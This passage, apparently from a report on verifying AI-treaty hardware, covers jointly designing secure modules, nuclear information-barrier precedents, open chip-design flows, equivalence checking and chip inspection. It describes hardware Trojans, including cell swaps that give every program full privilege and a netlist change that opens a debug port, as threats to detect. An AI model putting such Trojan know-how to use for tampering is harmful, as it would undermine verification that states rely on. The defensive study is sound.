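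Combining components could mean using one processor from each state, or swapping enclosures. In a swap, state A would build the enclosures for the chips in state B's data centres, and B would build A's. Each would want its enclosures to be strong, because its rival would be the one trying to open them. A secret weakness would be of little use to the builder without physical access to the chips. Aarne and Petrie would not have states swap guarantee processors in this way, because A could hide a flaw that let it restrict B's chips.

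Aarne and Petrie think the guarantee processor's logic and software suit the first route. If two laboratories have the same RTL and the same mathematical statement of what it must never do, they can run the same proof, and it doesn't matter who wrote the code. An enclosure can't be proved secure in this way. Tests can show that particular people failed to break it with particular tools, but a state with a finer drill or a better laser might succeed. Existing enclosures may also be too weak for a treaty, so they favour designing new ones jointly.

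The random-number source and the tamper sensors complicate this division because they are analogue circuits on the same chip as the logic. The states should probably design them jointly too.

### A joint procedure, step by step

Aarne and Petrie's main demand is a detailed justification of each design choice. A full procedure built around it might run as follows.

1. The states agree on a threat model, a list of the attackers that the module must resist and the tools they have. Each state appears on it twice, as a host with the module in its laboratory and as a designer trying to leave in a weakness.
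2. For every choice, the engineers write down the options, their decision and a reason that refers to the threat model. If nobody can give a good reason for preferring one option, they take the simplest.
3. They generate arbitrary constants by a method that neither state controls.
4. Each state reviews the whole design in its own laboratories. The two then exchange their lists of flaws at the same moment, so that neither can trim its list to match the other's.
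5. They freeze the design. Both sign a fingerprint of all the files, including the exact versions of the software tools.
6. Any later change goes through the same steps for the parts it affects, and takes effect only when both states have signed it.

For the constants, cryptographers have a technique called commit and reveal. State A picks a long random number a and publishes its fingerprint, H(a). State B picks b and publishes H(b). Only then do they reveal the numbers, check them against the fingerprints and compute:

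constant = H(a, b)

Neither state can control the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The state that reveals second could refuse to continue if it disliked the constant. But its refusal would be public, and it would need about 1,000 attempts to get a constant with a weakness found in one of every thousand.

Designers often derive constants from the digits of a familiar number such as π instead, but this leaves them more freedom than it seems to. With 20 familiar numbers, ten fingerprint functions and ten ways of formatting the input, a designer can try 2,000 candidates in private. If one constant in 1,000 has a secret weakness, about two of the candidates will have it.

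Commit and reveal works only when any random value is acceptable. It could have produced the points in Dual_EC_DRBG so that nobody knew the number linking them. The tables in DES needed special properties, so the designers would have had to justify their selection.

The reviews in step 4 also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose A reports 12 flaws, B reports 10, and 8 are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10, which suggests that it finds about 80% of all flaws, so the design probably has about 12 / 0.8 = 15. The lists contain 14 different flaws, so about one is probably still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult flaws, and it cannot reveal a serious flaw that a state has decided to keep secret.

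### A dispute over random numbers

Suppose state A proposes a single noise source, which one of its companies supplies as a closed block. State B objects that A might be able to predict the block's output, and A cannot disprove this with statistical tests.

The engineers then list three alternatives. A could publish the drawing of its noise source, but B might still suspect a subtle bias. The factory could load all the secrets from outside, but then whoever operated the equipment could copy them. Or the chip could contain two noise sources, one designed by each state, and combine their bits with an exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

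If A has rigged its source, A knows each of that source's bits. But as long as B's bits are truly random, the combined bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and A can only guess which. The same is true if B has rigged its source, so each state needs to trust only its own.

The scheme fails if one source can read the other's bits before producing its own, because a rigged source could then choose bits that cancel them out. The written justification would forbid any connection between the sources and require both to deliver their bits before the chip combines them. Reviewers can check the RTL and layout for violations.

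Another disagreement is over whether reviewers can read the raw noise from the module's random number generator. They want to read it for testing, but a host could use the same access to learn the module's keys. The countries might allow this access only while the chip is in its test state, and block it permanently before the module creates any keys.

After the freeze, a firmware update could not repair a faulty noise source, so the states would need new masks and new chips. The rules for changes should therefore also cover how the states will monitor the data centres in the meantime, perhaps with more frequent inspections.

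### AVNG, built in Russia with American money

The closest precedents come from nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but a full radiation measurement could reveal how the weapon works. Engineers therefore put an information barrier around the detector, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only a yes or a no. But as Alexander Glaser explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can produce a yes whenever it wants.

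AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) grew out of a programme involving the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), all three took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF built it. Green and red lights showed whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material.

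The engineers kept the machine simple in several ways. One was to switch to ready-made industrial modules, each with a complete function of its own, as Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues describe in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*. The engineers had first built the electronics from individual components, but more than 100 signal lines made the result unreliable. The modules were also easier for an inspector to understand.

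They also split the work between two computers. One took the measurements and sent them to the other, which controlled the display. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues emphasise in *AVNG Authentication Features* that no information could flow back. The control computer could show full data for test items and only the lights for secret ones, but the measuring computer received no signal indicating which kind it was measuring, so it could not report test items accurately and falsify the rest. A treaty module could use the same separation to make cheating during tests harder.

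VNIIEF demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed events by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera and gave them unpredictable objects to show, such as an airline baggage tag.

*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the lights were correct for every item, including a radioactive decoy that contained no plutonium. The machine also shut down properly when the operators opened a door or cut the power. But the paper lists no measurement of the source that would have been the hardest test, whose mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the two thresholds.

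The Americans knew the plans well because both countries had written the specifications, but they still had to trust that the machine in the secure area matched the plans. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues describe a stronger form of joint design, in which each party builds a machine from the same plans and both repeatedly check that the two machines still match. They call AVNG only partly cooperative, and say that joint design would not completely solve the problem of authentication.

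### The UK–Norway information barrier

Britain and Norway came closer to that stronger form. In a project that began in 2007, their engineers agreed on a design, and each country built a prototype. The engineers chose cheap commercial parts, a modular layout and battery power. Because Britain must not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons, the first version detected radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

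In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and the British played the inspectors. The prototypes gave the right answer all four times. But NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) explains that the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. A green light also could not prove that the object was the declared weapon, because other objects might have the same property.

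The later version measured plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests in Scotland in 2012, followed by improvements and more tests in 2014. The engineers wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a compiler must translate it. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the processor runs. The designers of a treaty module would face the same choice for its firmware.

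After eight years, the two governments still called the barrier a research tool and warned that using it in practice would be difficult. An exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010 showed one reason why. The host refused to share plans of the building or details of the container, and the inspectors could not rule out that the detector was being deceived. An inspecting state that knew a module's design perfectly would have the same problem if it could not see what surrounded the module in a data centre.

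### A detector built on a 1970s processor

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that nobody had yet built an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, and proposed avoiding modern processors. The detector it describes uses the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers.

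They give two reasons to trust the 6502. Nobody in the 1970s could plausibly have planted a back door to defeat a warhead detector that no one had yet designed. The chip is also simple enough to understand completely. It has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. However, the 6502 is still being made, and the first reason does not apply to new chips, so the states would have to use old stock and check that nobody had swapped it.

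The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards and a standard radiation detector. It first measures a reference warhead and stores the result as a template. It then measures the warhead under inspection, sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts M with the template's counts T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

Suppose a band in the template has 20,000 counts. In a second measurement of the same object, chance would typically change the count by about 200, adding 200² / 20,000 = 2 to the total. An object with 5% more counts in that band would add 1,000² / 20,000 = 50. The states would agree in advance on the highest acceptable total. In tests with small radioactive sources, the prototype detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

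The processor receives its data from a converter chip, and a ready-made module powers the detector. The arguments for the 6502 do not automatically apply to either. A rigged converter could send false counts to a processor that has not been tampered with.

Speed would be the main obstacle in a data centre. The prototype needs about 50 microseconds to record each gamma ray as a single byte, so it can take in at most 20,000 bytes a second. That is more than enough for a warhead, which might produce 2,000 counts a second. But network cards, which Petrie and Aarne would adapt as guarantee processors, carry up to 100 gigabytes a second, five million times the prototype's limit.

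A 6502 could do some tasks that don't need speed. A typical digital signature takes roughly 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each made up of 1,024 single-byte multiplications. At about 100 clock cycles per byte multiplication, the 6502 would need some 400 million cycles, or about seven minutes at one megahertz. That would be fast enough for a daily report, but the Apple's memory is in separate chips with exposed connections, so a host could read the private key.

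The states might use a fast modern chip to collect the data and a vintage chip as a barrier that controls what is released. One American warhead detector similarly used a Windows computer for the measurements and a simple 8-bit processor for the barrier. This design would reassure the host, because a simple barrier is easier to check for leaks. It would reassure the inspecting state much less, because that state would still have to trust the fast chip's figures.

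A somewhat newer processor would not solve this. Another American detector used a 66-megahertz Intel 486, which also predates any plan for an AI treaty. But that chip has more than a million transistors, so it is much harder to check, and it is still far too slow to monitor the network.

### What joint work reveals, delays and misses

Joint design would teach each state something about the other's methods. Fully justifying a design choice may require describing the attack it prevents, which is why IBM's designers did not explain how they chose the tables in DES. Even an unexplained objection gives the rival a hint. The states could agree to accept only reasons based on published research, but then they might leave the module open to attacks that one of them knew about. Enclosures are especially sensitive because states use similar techniques to protect their own military equipment.

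AVNG suggests rival states may sometimes have less to learn from each other than they fear. Russia's information barrier closely resembled earlier American ones. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) attributes the resemblance mainly to the similar secrets both countries had to protect, rather than to their cooperation.

The work is also slow. Engineers published AVNG's general requirements in 2001 and demonstrated the machine in 2009. Early on, the two teams met twice a year and held monthly calls, but Luke thinks they needed more contact. Staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all caused delays. He still concludes that adversaries can design such a system together, with a great deal of effort.

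Starting before a treaty exists would help, but Luke thinks states cannot jointly design a general measuring system without knowing what it must measure. Norway and the United Kingdom similarly found that the risks to guard against depend on the inspection procedure. This problem is less serious for a root of trust, because almost any AI treaty would need protected keys, start-up checks and signatures. The states could design those parts early and design the program that counts operations after agreeing on the rules.

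They could also begin with a weaker module. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt an interim standard based on existing technology. History offers some support for this approach, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The danger is that states would keep the interim modules for years because replacing them would be expensive.

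Adding more countries would slow the work further. MacArthur and colleagues say that joint design is already extremely difficult for two parties, but Norway and the United Kingdom expect the wider world to trust a multinational process more. A reasonable compromise would be for the two main rivals to design the module and invite other countries to review it before the freeze.

Finally, a state that secretly knows of attacks would keep its advantage, because both states could approve a design choice for a good reason while only one knew how to exploit it. Having equal numbers of engineers would not prevent this if one country had more experience in breaking hardware. Using two noise sources reduces the problem for random numbers, and Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar approach for enclosures, with one state's casing inside the other's. A host would have to defeat both casings, but the second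 would make cooling and repairs harder.

Even a flawless joint design does not settle who handles the module last. MacArthur and colleagues point out that one party must be the last to have access to any verification machine. The other party then needs a way to confirm that the machine is still the one they designed.

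## From published source code to the layout sent to the factory

To confirm that a chip is the one they designed, the states need a layout to compare it with. The published RTL doesn't determine that layout, because software can produce an enormous number of correct layouts from it.

*Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compares open and commercial design tools using the same RTL, manufacturing process and target speed. For a small control circuit, the open tools used 828 standard cells and the commercial tools used 497. The open layout was 53% larger and would use an estimated 118% more power, but both did the same job. A 50-gate Trojan would go unnoticed in a difference of 331 cells, so the states can't judge a layout by its size or appearance. They have to check each step that produced it, or repeat the steps and compare the results.

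### The steps and their confidential files

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What is usually confidential | How a change could enter unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | RTL, speed targets, data on the standard cells | Netlist | The code of commercial tools; the cell data | The tool or its operator adds gates, or removes protective ones |
| Test insertion | Netlist | Netlist with circuits for factory tests | The code of commercial tools | The test circuits give access to a register that holds a key |
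| Placement | Netlist, outlines of cells and memory blocks | A position for every cell, and extra gates that strengthen signals | Outlines and electrical data | A few harmful gates hide among thousands of legitimate extra ones |
| Routing | Positions, the foundry's wiring rules | A nearly complete layout | The wiring rules | Someone makes a wire too weak to work reliably, or runs it beside a secret signal |
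| Finishing and checks | Layout, the foundry's rule files | The GDSII file for the masks | Rule files, full drawings of cells and memories | Someone edits the file after the last check |

Test insertion, the step that adds circuits for factory testing, can expose a security chip's keys. A finished chip contains thousands of flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, and most have no direct connection to the outside. Engineers therefore link them into a scan chain, which lets a factory tester load any state, run the chip for one clock tick and read out the result. An attacker who gains access to the chain can read out a key in the same way. Manufacturers can cut off the chain with fuses after testing, but Henkes, Reith and colleagues report in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* that they could locate a chain's flip-flops with optical probes and extract their data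 even with test access disabled. The two states might prefer to leave scan chains out of the circuits that handle keys and accept weaker factory tests of those circuits.

### What an equivalence check proves

Suppose a module's debug port should open only if the chip is in its test state (a = 1), and either an engineer has entered the right password (b = 1) or the factory tester is present (c = 1):

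port = a AND (b OR c)

This takes two gates. Synthesis might produce three instead, (a AND b) OR (a AND c), because they suit the available cells better. An equivalence checker combines the outputs of the two versions with an exclusive-or (XOR) and asks a solver to find inputs that produce a 1, which would reveal a difference. None of the eight combinations does, so the versions are equivalent. Now suppose someone alters the netlist:

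port = (a AND b) OR c

The solver finds a = 0 and c = 1. The altered port opens in a production chip for anyone who can imitate the factory tester.

A person could check eight combinations by hand, but if the port opened for one secret 64-bit number, finding it by trying a billion numbers a second could take 585 years. A solver analyzes the structure of the gates, so it doesn't have to try each number. When a circuit is too complicated for the solver, the result is "unproven", and engineers have to investigate.

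A real circuit's output also depends on its earlier inputs. One command in Yosys, a widely used open-source synthesis program, proves that if two circuits have matched for a certain number of clock ticks, they will keep matching. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* calls this a weak definition of equivalence and suggests also simulating the first ticks after a reset. The countries in the treaty should run that simulation, because a root of trust does its most important work soon after power-on.

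RTL can also leave some values undefined, and the synthesis tool may then choose any convenient value. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains that the equivalence check then runs in one direction only. It confirms that the netlist does only what the RTL allows, but the RTL may allow more than the netlist does. If the RTL did not specify the debug port's behavior in an unused life-cycle state, a netlist that opened the port in that state would pass the check. The treaty parties could forbid undefined values in security circuits, or prove on the RTL that the port stays closed whatever the undefined values are.

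Several things remain outside the check:

- **Memory blocks.** The checker usually treats a large memory as a sealed box. It confirms that the same signals go in and assumes that the same ones come out. YosysHQ's *Getting Started* converts a small processor's registers into flip-flops to include them, but Earl Grey's 128 kilobytes of working memory would become more than a million flip-flops. Designers can also hide extra memory, as bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) warns.
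- **Analogue circuits.** The noise source and the tamper sensors have no gates to compare.
- **Timing.** Both correct versions of the debug port fail if a signal arrives after the clock tick. A separate program checks this with the foundry's figures for delays, and false figures could hide a circuit that fails when it is hot.
- **Protection against power measurements.** Masking might combine a secret bit s with a random bit m and remove m later, as in (s XOR m) XOR m. Logically this equals s, so synthesis may delete both operations as pointless. The circuit would still pass the check, but it would have lost its protection.

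### Comparing the layout with the netlist

Because placement adds gates, the states should compare the RTL with the final netlist, not the one from synthesis. Another program then works out which transistors and wires the shapes in the layout form, and compares that circuit with the final netlist. This second comparison is called layout versus schematic. Together, the two comparisons check the layout against the RTL.

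The second comparison requires the foundry's files. If the supplier of the standard cells provides only an outline of each cell, the program can check the wires between cells but not the transistors inside them. The supplier could then draw a cell labelled "AND" that behaves differently in rare conditions, and every AND gate in the chip would contain the flaw.

A design-rule check tests whether the factory can reliably print the shapes. Foundries write their rules for particular commercial programs. *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023), from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, identifies the lack of a standard format for these checks as a problem. A state that wanted to use its own program would first have to translate the foundry's rules.

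### Rebuilding the layout in both countries

Each state could also repeat the whole process in its own laboratory, using the frozen RTL, tools, settings and process design kit to produce the layout, and then compute a fingerprint of the file. If the fingerprints match, nobody altered the layout by hand.

Small differences can keep two layouts from matching. GDSII files contain dates, placement programs often start from random numbers, and some results depend on how many processors shared the work. The states would have to set all of these in advance and make no manual corrections. Kourzanov and Anmol (2026) argue in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* that engineers anywhere should be able to reproduce every output bit for bit. They ran a standard set of tests on five software models of RISC-V processors using Guix, which builds software from exact recipes and identifies each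 input by a cryptographic hash. They have not yet extended the method to layout.

A rebuild does not help if the layout tool adds a Trojan, because both states would get the same altered layout. An equivalence check could still find the extra logic, provided the checker came from someone other than the layout tool's maker. A checker doesn't have to produce a good layout, so it can be simpler than a layout tool, and each state could write its own.

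Open tools avoid a problem with commercial ones, which is that both states would need the same version and permission to use it. China could not count on getting that permission, because the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks in 2025.

### Open tools and open process kits

The usual open route combines Yosys, which handles synthesis, with OpenROAD, which places and routes the gates. The University of California, San Diego, has led OpenROAD since 2018, with early funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Chinese reviewers might distrust that origin, but they can read the code. *iEDA* (2023) describes another open toolkit, developed mainly in China, which engineers used for three chips in 110 nm and 28 nm processes. This toolkit relies on Yosys for synthesis and on commercial programs for the final checks, so it does not provide full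 independence.

Open tools are of limited use with a confidential process design kit. *BLAKE2s hashing accelerator*, the engineer Essenceia's account of making a chip alone, lists three open kits: SkyWater 130 nm, GlobalFoundries 180 nm and IHP 130 nm. SkyWater and GlobalFoundries are American companies, and IHP is a German research institute. The numbers describe generations of manufacturing technology, with larger numbers meaning larger features. If everything scaled in proportion, a circuit would take up almost twice the area at 180 nm as at 130 nm.

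SkyWater's kit became popular through shared production runs, in which many small designs split the cost of one set of masks. Efabless, which organised many of these runs, closed in 2025. Essenceia used another organiser, Tiny Tapeout.

The most ambitious published result is Basilisk, a chip that uses IHP's kit and can run Linux. In *Basilisk*, Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) describe its design, for which the RTL, tools, standard cells and process kit are all open. By improving Yosys and its settings, they reduced the chip's logic by almost 40% without changing its function. Their best results for area and speed were each within 50% of a commercial tool's. In a second paper called *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) report that the finished chip measures 34 square millimetres and runs at 62 megahertz at its normal voltage. Synthesis and layout took about 26 hours on a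 server processor, which is short enough for either state to repeat them. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) still called Basilisk the largest design made entirely with open files and tools.

### The German security chip

A German project came closer to the kind of module a treaty would need. Universities, research institutes and companies began the government-funded work in March 2021 to find out whether open tools could produce a hardware security module, mainly for cars. Henkes and colleagues describe a chip with an open RISC-V processor, an encryption circuit and 256 kilobytes of working memory. They used Yosys and OpenROAD, and published the RTL, the firmware tools and the design environment.

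Some steps still depended on closed tools or files. IHP's open kit did not exist when the project started, so the first two chips used its confidential one. Commercial programs inserted the scan chain and ran the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, which found no errors. The factory then changed the checked layout by using its own software to add metal fill, small pieces of metal that keep each layer flat. In a treaty project, the factory would have to return the filled layout so that both states could check it again.

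A software fault also forced the team to switch off the part of the flow that chooses the best size for each gate, so they settled for a clock speed of 25 megahertz. The chip's most serious gap was that it had no non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and no trustworthy random-number generator. The team found no suitable open components for either. Without them, the chip could not safely generate a private key, keep it through a power cut or permanently record that it had left its test state.

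The project produced working hardware in about 18 months. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* reports that the team sent three designs to the factory in 2023, and that both chips made with the confidential kit worked. The team moved the third design to a newer OpenROAD flow that supports IHP's open kit, and that chip was still being tested at the time of that report. No public result of the test has been found.

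According to a 2023 press release on idw, a German science news service, the engineers also extended their design language so that later steps would not remove security circuits as superfluous. Another of their tools automatically adds random masks to encryption circuits. The masked circuits passed leakage tests on a reprogrammable chip, but the team had not yet repeated the tests on the manufactured chips.

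A follow-up project, DI-SIGN-HEP, builds on Caliptra. In July 2025 IHP announced that two companies would supply one-time-programmable memory and a physically unclonable function for use with its open kit. These components could fill part of the gap, but the offer covers only non-commercial academic research, and the announcement includes no commitment to publish the circuits' internal drawings. IHP expected that chips with these components could first be manufactured by mid-2026, and no results have appeared since.

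### Whether a security module can use an older process

A module that only protects keys, checks firmware and signs reports does not need to be fast. The signature that would take a 1970s processor about seven minutes needs about 256,000 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. If each multiplication takes ten clock cycles, the German chip would finish them in about a tenth of a second. Higher power use also matters little when the accelerator consumes 1,200 watts.

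Chip area is a larger drawback, but probably an acceptable one. Adams Bridge, Caliptra's signature block, contains roughly as much logic as all of Basilisk, so a module that included it would be a large chip at 130 nm.

Memory is the main obstacle. At the density of the German chip, replacing Earl Grey's one megabyte of flash with ordinary working memory would take about 41 square millimetres, more than the entire area of Basilisk, and the contents would still be lost when the power failed. The module could store encrypted firmware and records in a separate flash chip, but the host could later restore an old copy with a lower compute count. Frequent reports would limit this, because the inspecting state would notice if a total fell below one it had already received. A physically unclonable function could recreate the key at each start, as Bellemare proposes, but it cannot record a change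 such as the chip leaving its test state. The module therefore needs at least a small amount of one-time-programmable memory whose layout both states can inspect.

Fraunhofer's institutes chose a newer process for a different German chip. Design & Reuse's *»Made in Germany« Security Chip Serves as a Root of Trust* reported in July 2026 that they had based the chip on OpenTitan and that GlobalFoundries had made it in Dresden at 22 nm. GlobalFoundries' open design kit covers 180 nm, not this process. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Taping-out Open-Source Hardware and the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), an engineer who led such work warns that OpenTitan is still hard to turn into a chip, even though its RTL is public. A foundry could show its confidential files to both governments, but outside reviewers would not see them, and the American export exemption for published technology would not apply.

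If the states cannot have both open tools and an open kit, the kit is probably more important. They can use their own programs to check the output of a closed tool, but checking a transistor requires seeing its drawing.

An older process would not suit a guarantee processor that has to encrypt all of a network card's traffic. At 62 megahertz, the processor would have to encrypt about 100 16-byte blocks per clock cycle to keep up with 100 gigabytes a second. If the states paired a small trusted processor with fast encryption circuits, they could make the processor at 130 nm but would need a newer process for the encryption circuits. The encryption chip would handle the host's data and supply the samples for the reports, so both states would have to trust a layout they could check less thoroughly.

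## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design

Once both states have approved a layout, they know what every shape on the finished chip should look like. The foundry then makes thousands of chips, which the states have to check against the layout. The most thorough check destroys the chip. Non-destructive methods show much less, so the states would probably need to use several.

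### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors lie at the bottom of a stack, under several layers of metal wiring. A scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample, can show single transistors, but only at the surface. Inspectors can therefore strip the layers from the top and photograph each in turn. They can also turn the chip over and remove silicon from the back until the lowest layers appear, which takes only one round of preparation:

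1. Inspectors take the chip out of its package and thin it from the back, using chemicals and polishing.
2. The microscope takes several thousand pictures of the exposed surface.
3. Software stitches the pictures into a single image.
4. The software lines this image up with the approved layout, which gives the type of standard cell that should be at each position.
5. It cuts out the picture of each cell, turns it the right way round and compares it with a reference picture for that type.
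6. People examine the cells that the software flags.

The most useful details in these pictures are the vias, tiny metal connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. Most types of cell have their own pattern of dots. But the pictures don't show the upper wiring, so a chip with a rerouted wire could pass. To check the wiring, inspectors would have to strip another sample from the top.

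### A test on four chips

*Red team vs. blue team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the starting point for judging this method. They used four chips that Moos had designed for his doctorate, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files in 40 places. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

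Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports finding 37 of the 40 alterations. All three missed alterations were on the 28 nm chip, which had smaller features than the other three chips. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. A person would have to check each of these, which is practical.

On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The team expected better results from a clean room and an electron microscope designed for photographing chips.

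### Cells that look alike

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same pictures to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the three misses. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the effects of dirt and noise. They then compared types with the same width but different functions. If two cells have 16 dots between them and 12 of these match, the similarity score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

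The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three larger processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cells with different functions had matching patterns at 28 nm, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it.

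The five pairs at 28 nm cover nine cell types, which account for about 9,600 cells on the chip. If the foundry had swapped any of these cells for its partner, this method would almost certainly have missed it. A sharper image would not help much, because both cells in a pair have their dots in the same places.

Dorschel and colleagues also used their dot patterns to search for the 40 original alterations. Of these, 24 replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

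| Process | Puschner: swaps found | Puschner: false alarms | Dorschel: swaps found | Dorschel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but on the 65 nm chip it misidentified bright image flaws as vias. The older method compares whole images and is less affected by such flaws, so the researchers suggest using both. The analysis ran on a laptop and took about five hours for the 90 nm chip and about 26 hours for the 28 nm chip, including a few hours of manual checking. Most of the cost is in preparing the sample and operating the microscope.

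A hostile foundry would swap cells that look alike. Moos had not picked cells for their resemblance, so finding all 24 swaps offers only limited reassurance. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs, their method failed for nearly all cells in the pairs with matching patterns.

To show what a foundry could do with such swaps, the researchers laid out Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan, for the 65 nm and 28 nm processes and replaced two or three cells in each layout with look-alikes. The altered processor gives every program the highest level of access, so any program could read protected keys or bypass firmware checks. Earl Grey has a second copy of Ibex running in lockstep with the first, which should expose a change made to only one copy but not the same change made to both. Nobody manufactured the altered processors. The researchers concluded from existing pictures of the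 same cells that the inspection would have missed the swaps.

### Keeping look-alikes out of the design

The states could guard against this kind of swap before they freeze the layout. Engineers would compare all the cells in the library once, then tell the design software not to use any cell with a look-alike. The foundry could still substitute one of the excluded cells, but the substitute would look different from the cell that should be there.

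Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types, each of which comes in eight variants, from the 28 nm Ibex layout. This increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. With an open process design kit, engineers could compare the cell drawings directly, without a microscope. The researchers also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cell types share a pattern.

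The tests covered only four libraries, one of them at 28 nm. An older process would probably be safer than 28 nm, but the 90 nm library also had a matching pair, so the states should not assume that a 130 nm library has none.

A more serious limitation is that the study considers only a foundry that swaps cells from its own library. Dorschel and colleagues say no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. They treat that as an extreme case, but under a treaty the foundry might take orders from a rival government.

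### Photographing a chip through its back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of this light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) uses it to photograph circuits through the back of a chip, with a pair of small infrared lamps and a consumer camera whose infrared filter has been removed. The method works on a chip already soldered to its circuit board, as long as the package leaves the back of the silicon bare, as several common types do.

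This would let inspectors check the module that will go into the data centre. With an electron microscope, they can check only a sample from the same batch. They could send the module itself to an X-ray laboratory, but someone might swap or alter it on the way back.

However, the pictures are coarse. At best, each pixel covers about 1.1 micrometres, while a logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. Huang could still count the large blocks on a chip, such as memories and data converters, and estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns. That would make it difficult to hide a large extra memory. If gate height scaled in proportion to the process size, a gate in a 130 nm process would be about 3.7 micrometres tall, or about three pixels. Inspectors might then be able to see that a gate was there, but probably not what type it was.

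Huang would combine infrared pictures of the chip with tests that the chip runs on itself. An altered chip could contain an extra circuit that supplies the right answers whenever a test begins. Designers can mix data from the chip's normal operation into the test result, so that the extra circuit would need more memory and more gates to fake it. With enough data, the circuit would be large enough to show up in an infrared picture. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough in a 28 nm process, but he calls this a rough calculation.

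Infrared microscopes with a silicon lens pressed against the chip can show finer detail, but they are slow. According to *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016), a conventional scanning microscope of this kind would need several hours to tens of days to cover a whole chip.

Leaving the back of the chip bare so that inspectors can see it would also help a host state attack the chip with lasers or optical probes. The module's secure enclosure would prevent these attacks, but it would block the inspectors' view. The two states could together photograph every module just before closing its enclosure, and rely on the enclosure after that.

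### X-rays

X-rays can show a chip's wiring and transistors in three dimensions without removing any layers. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a computer, rather than a lens, forms the picture by combining many separate measurements. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) recounts that researchers imaged a chip made in a 22 nm process at a resolution of 14.6 nm in 2017. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that the same group later reached 4 nm.

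That would be enough to check any process that a treaty module is likely to use, but the sample was tiny. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes it as a piece less than five micrometres across from a commercial chip, so somebody had to cut up the chip first. A variant called laminography suits whole, flat chips better. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes scanning a chip made on a 16 nm process at a resolution of 18.9 nm. Such scans typically take measurements at several hundred positions from each of a few thousand angles, or roughly a million measurements in total.

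All these results required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays. The United States and China both have synchrotrons, so each could scan samples at home, but neither could scan every module.

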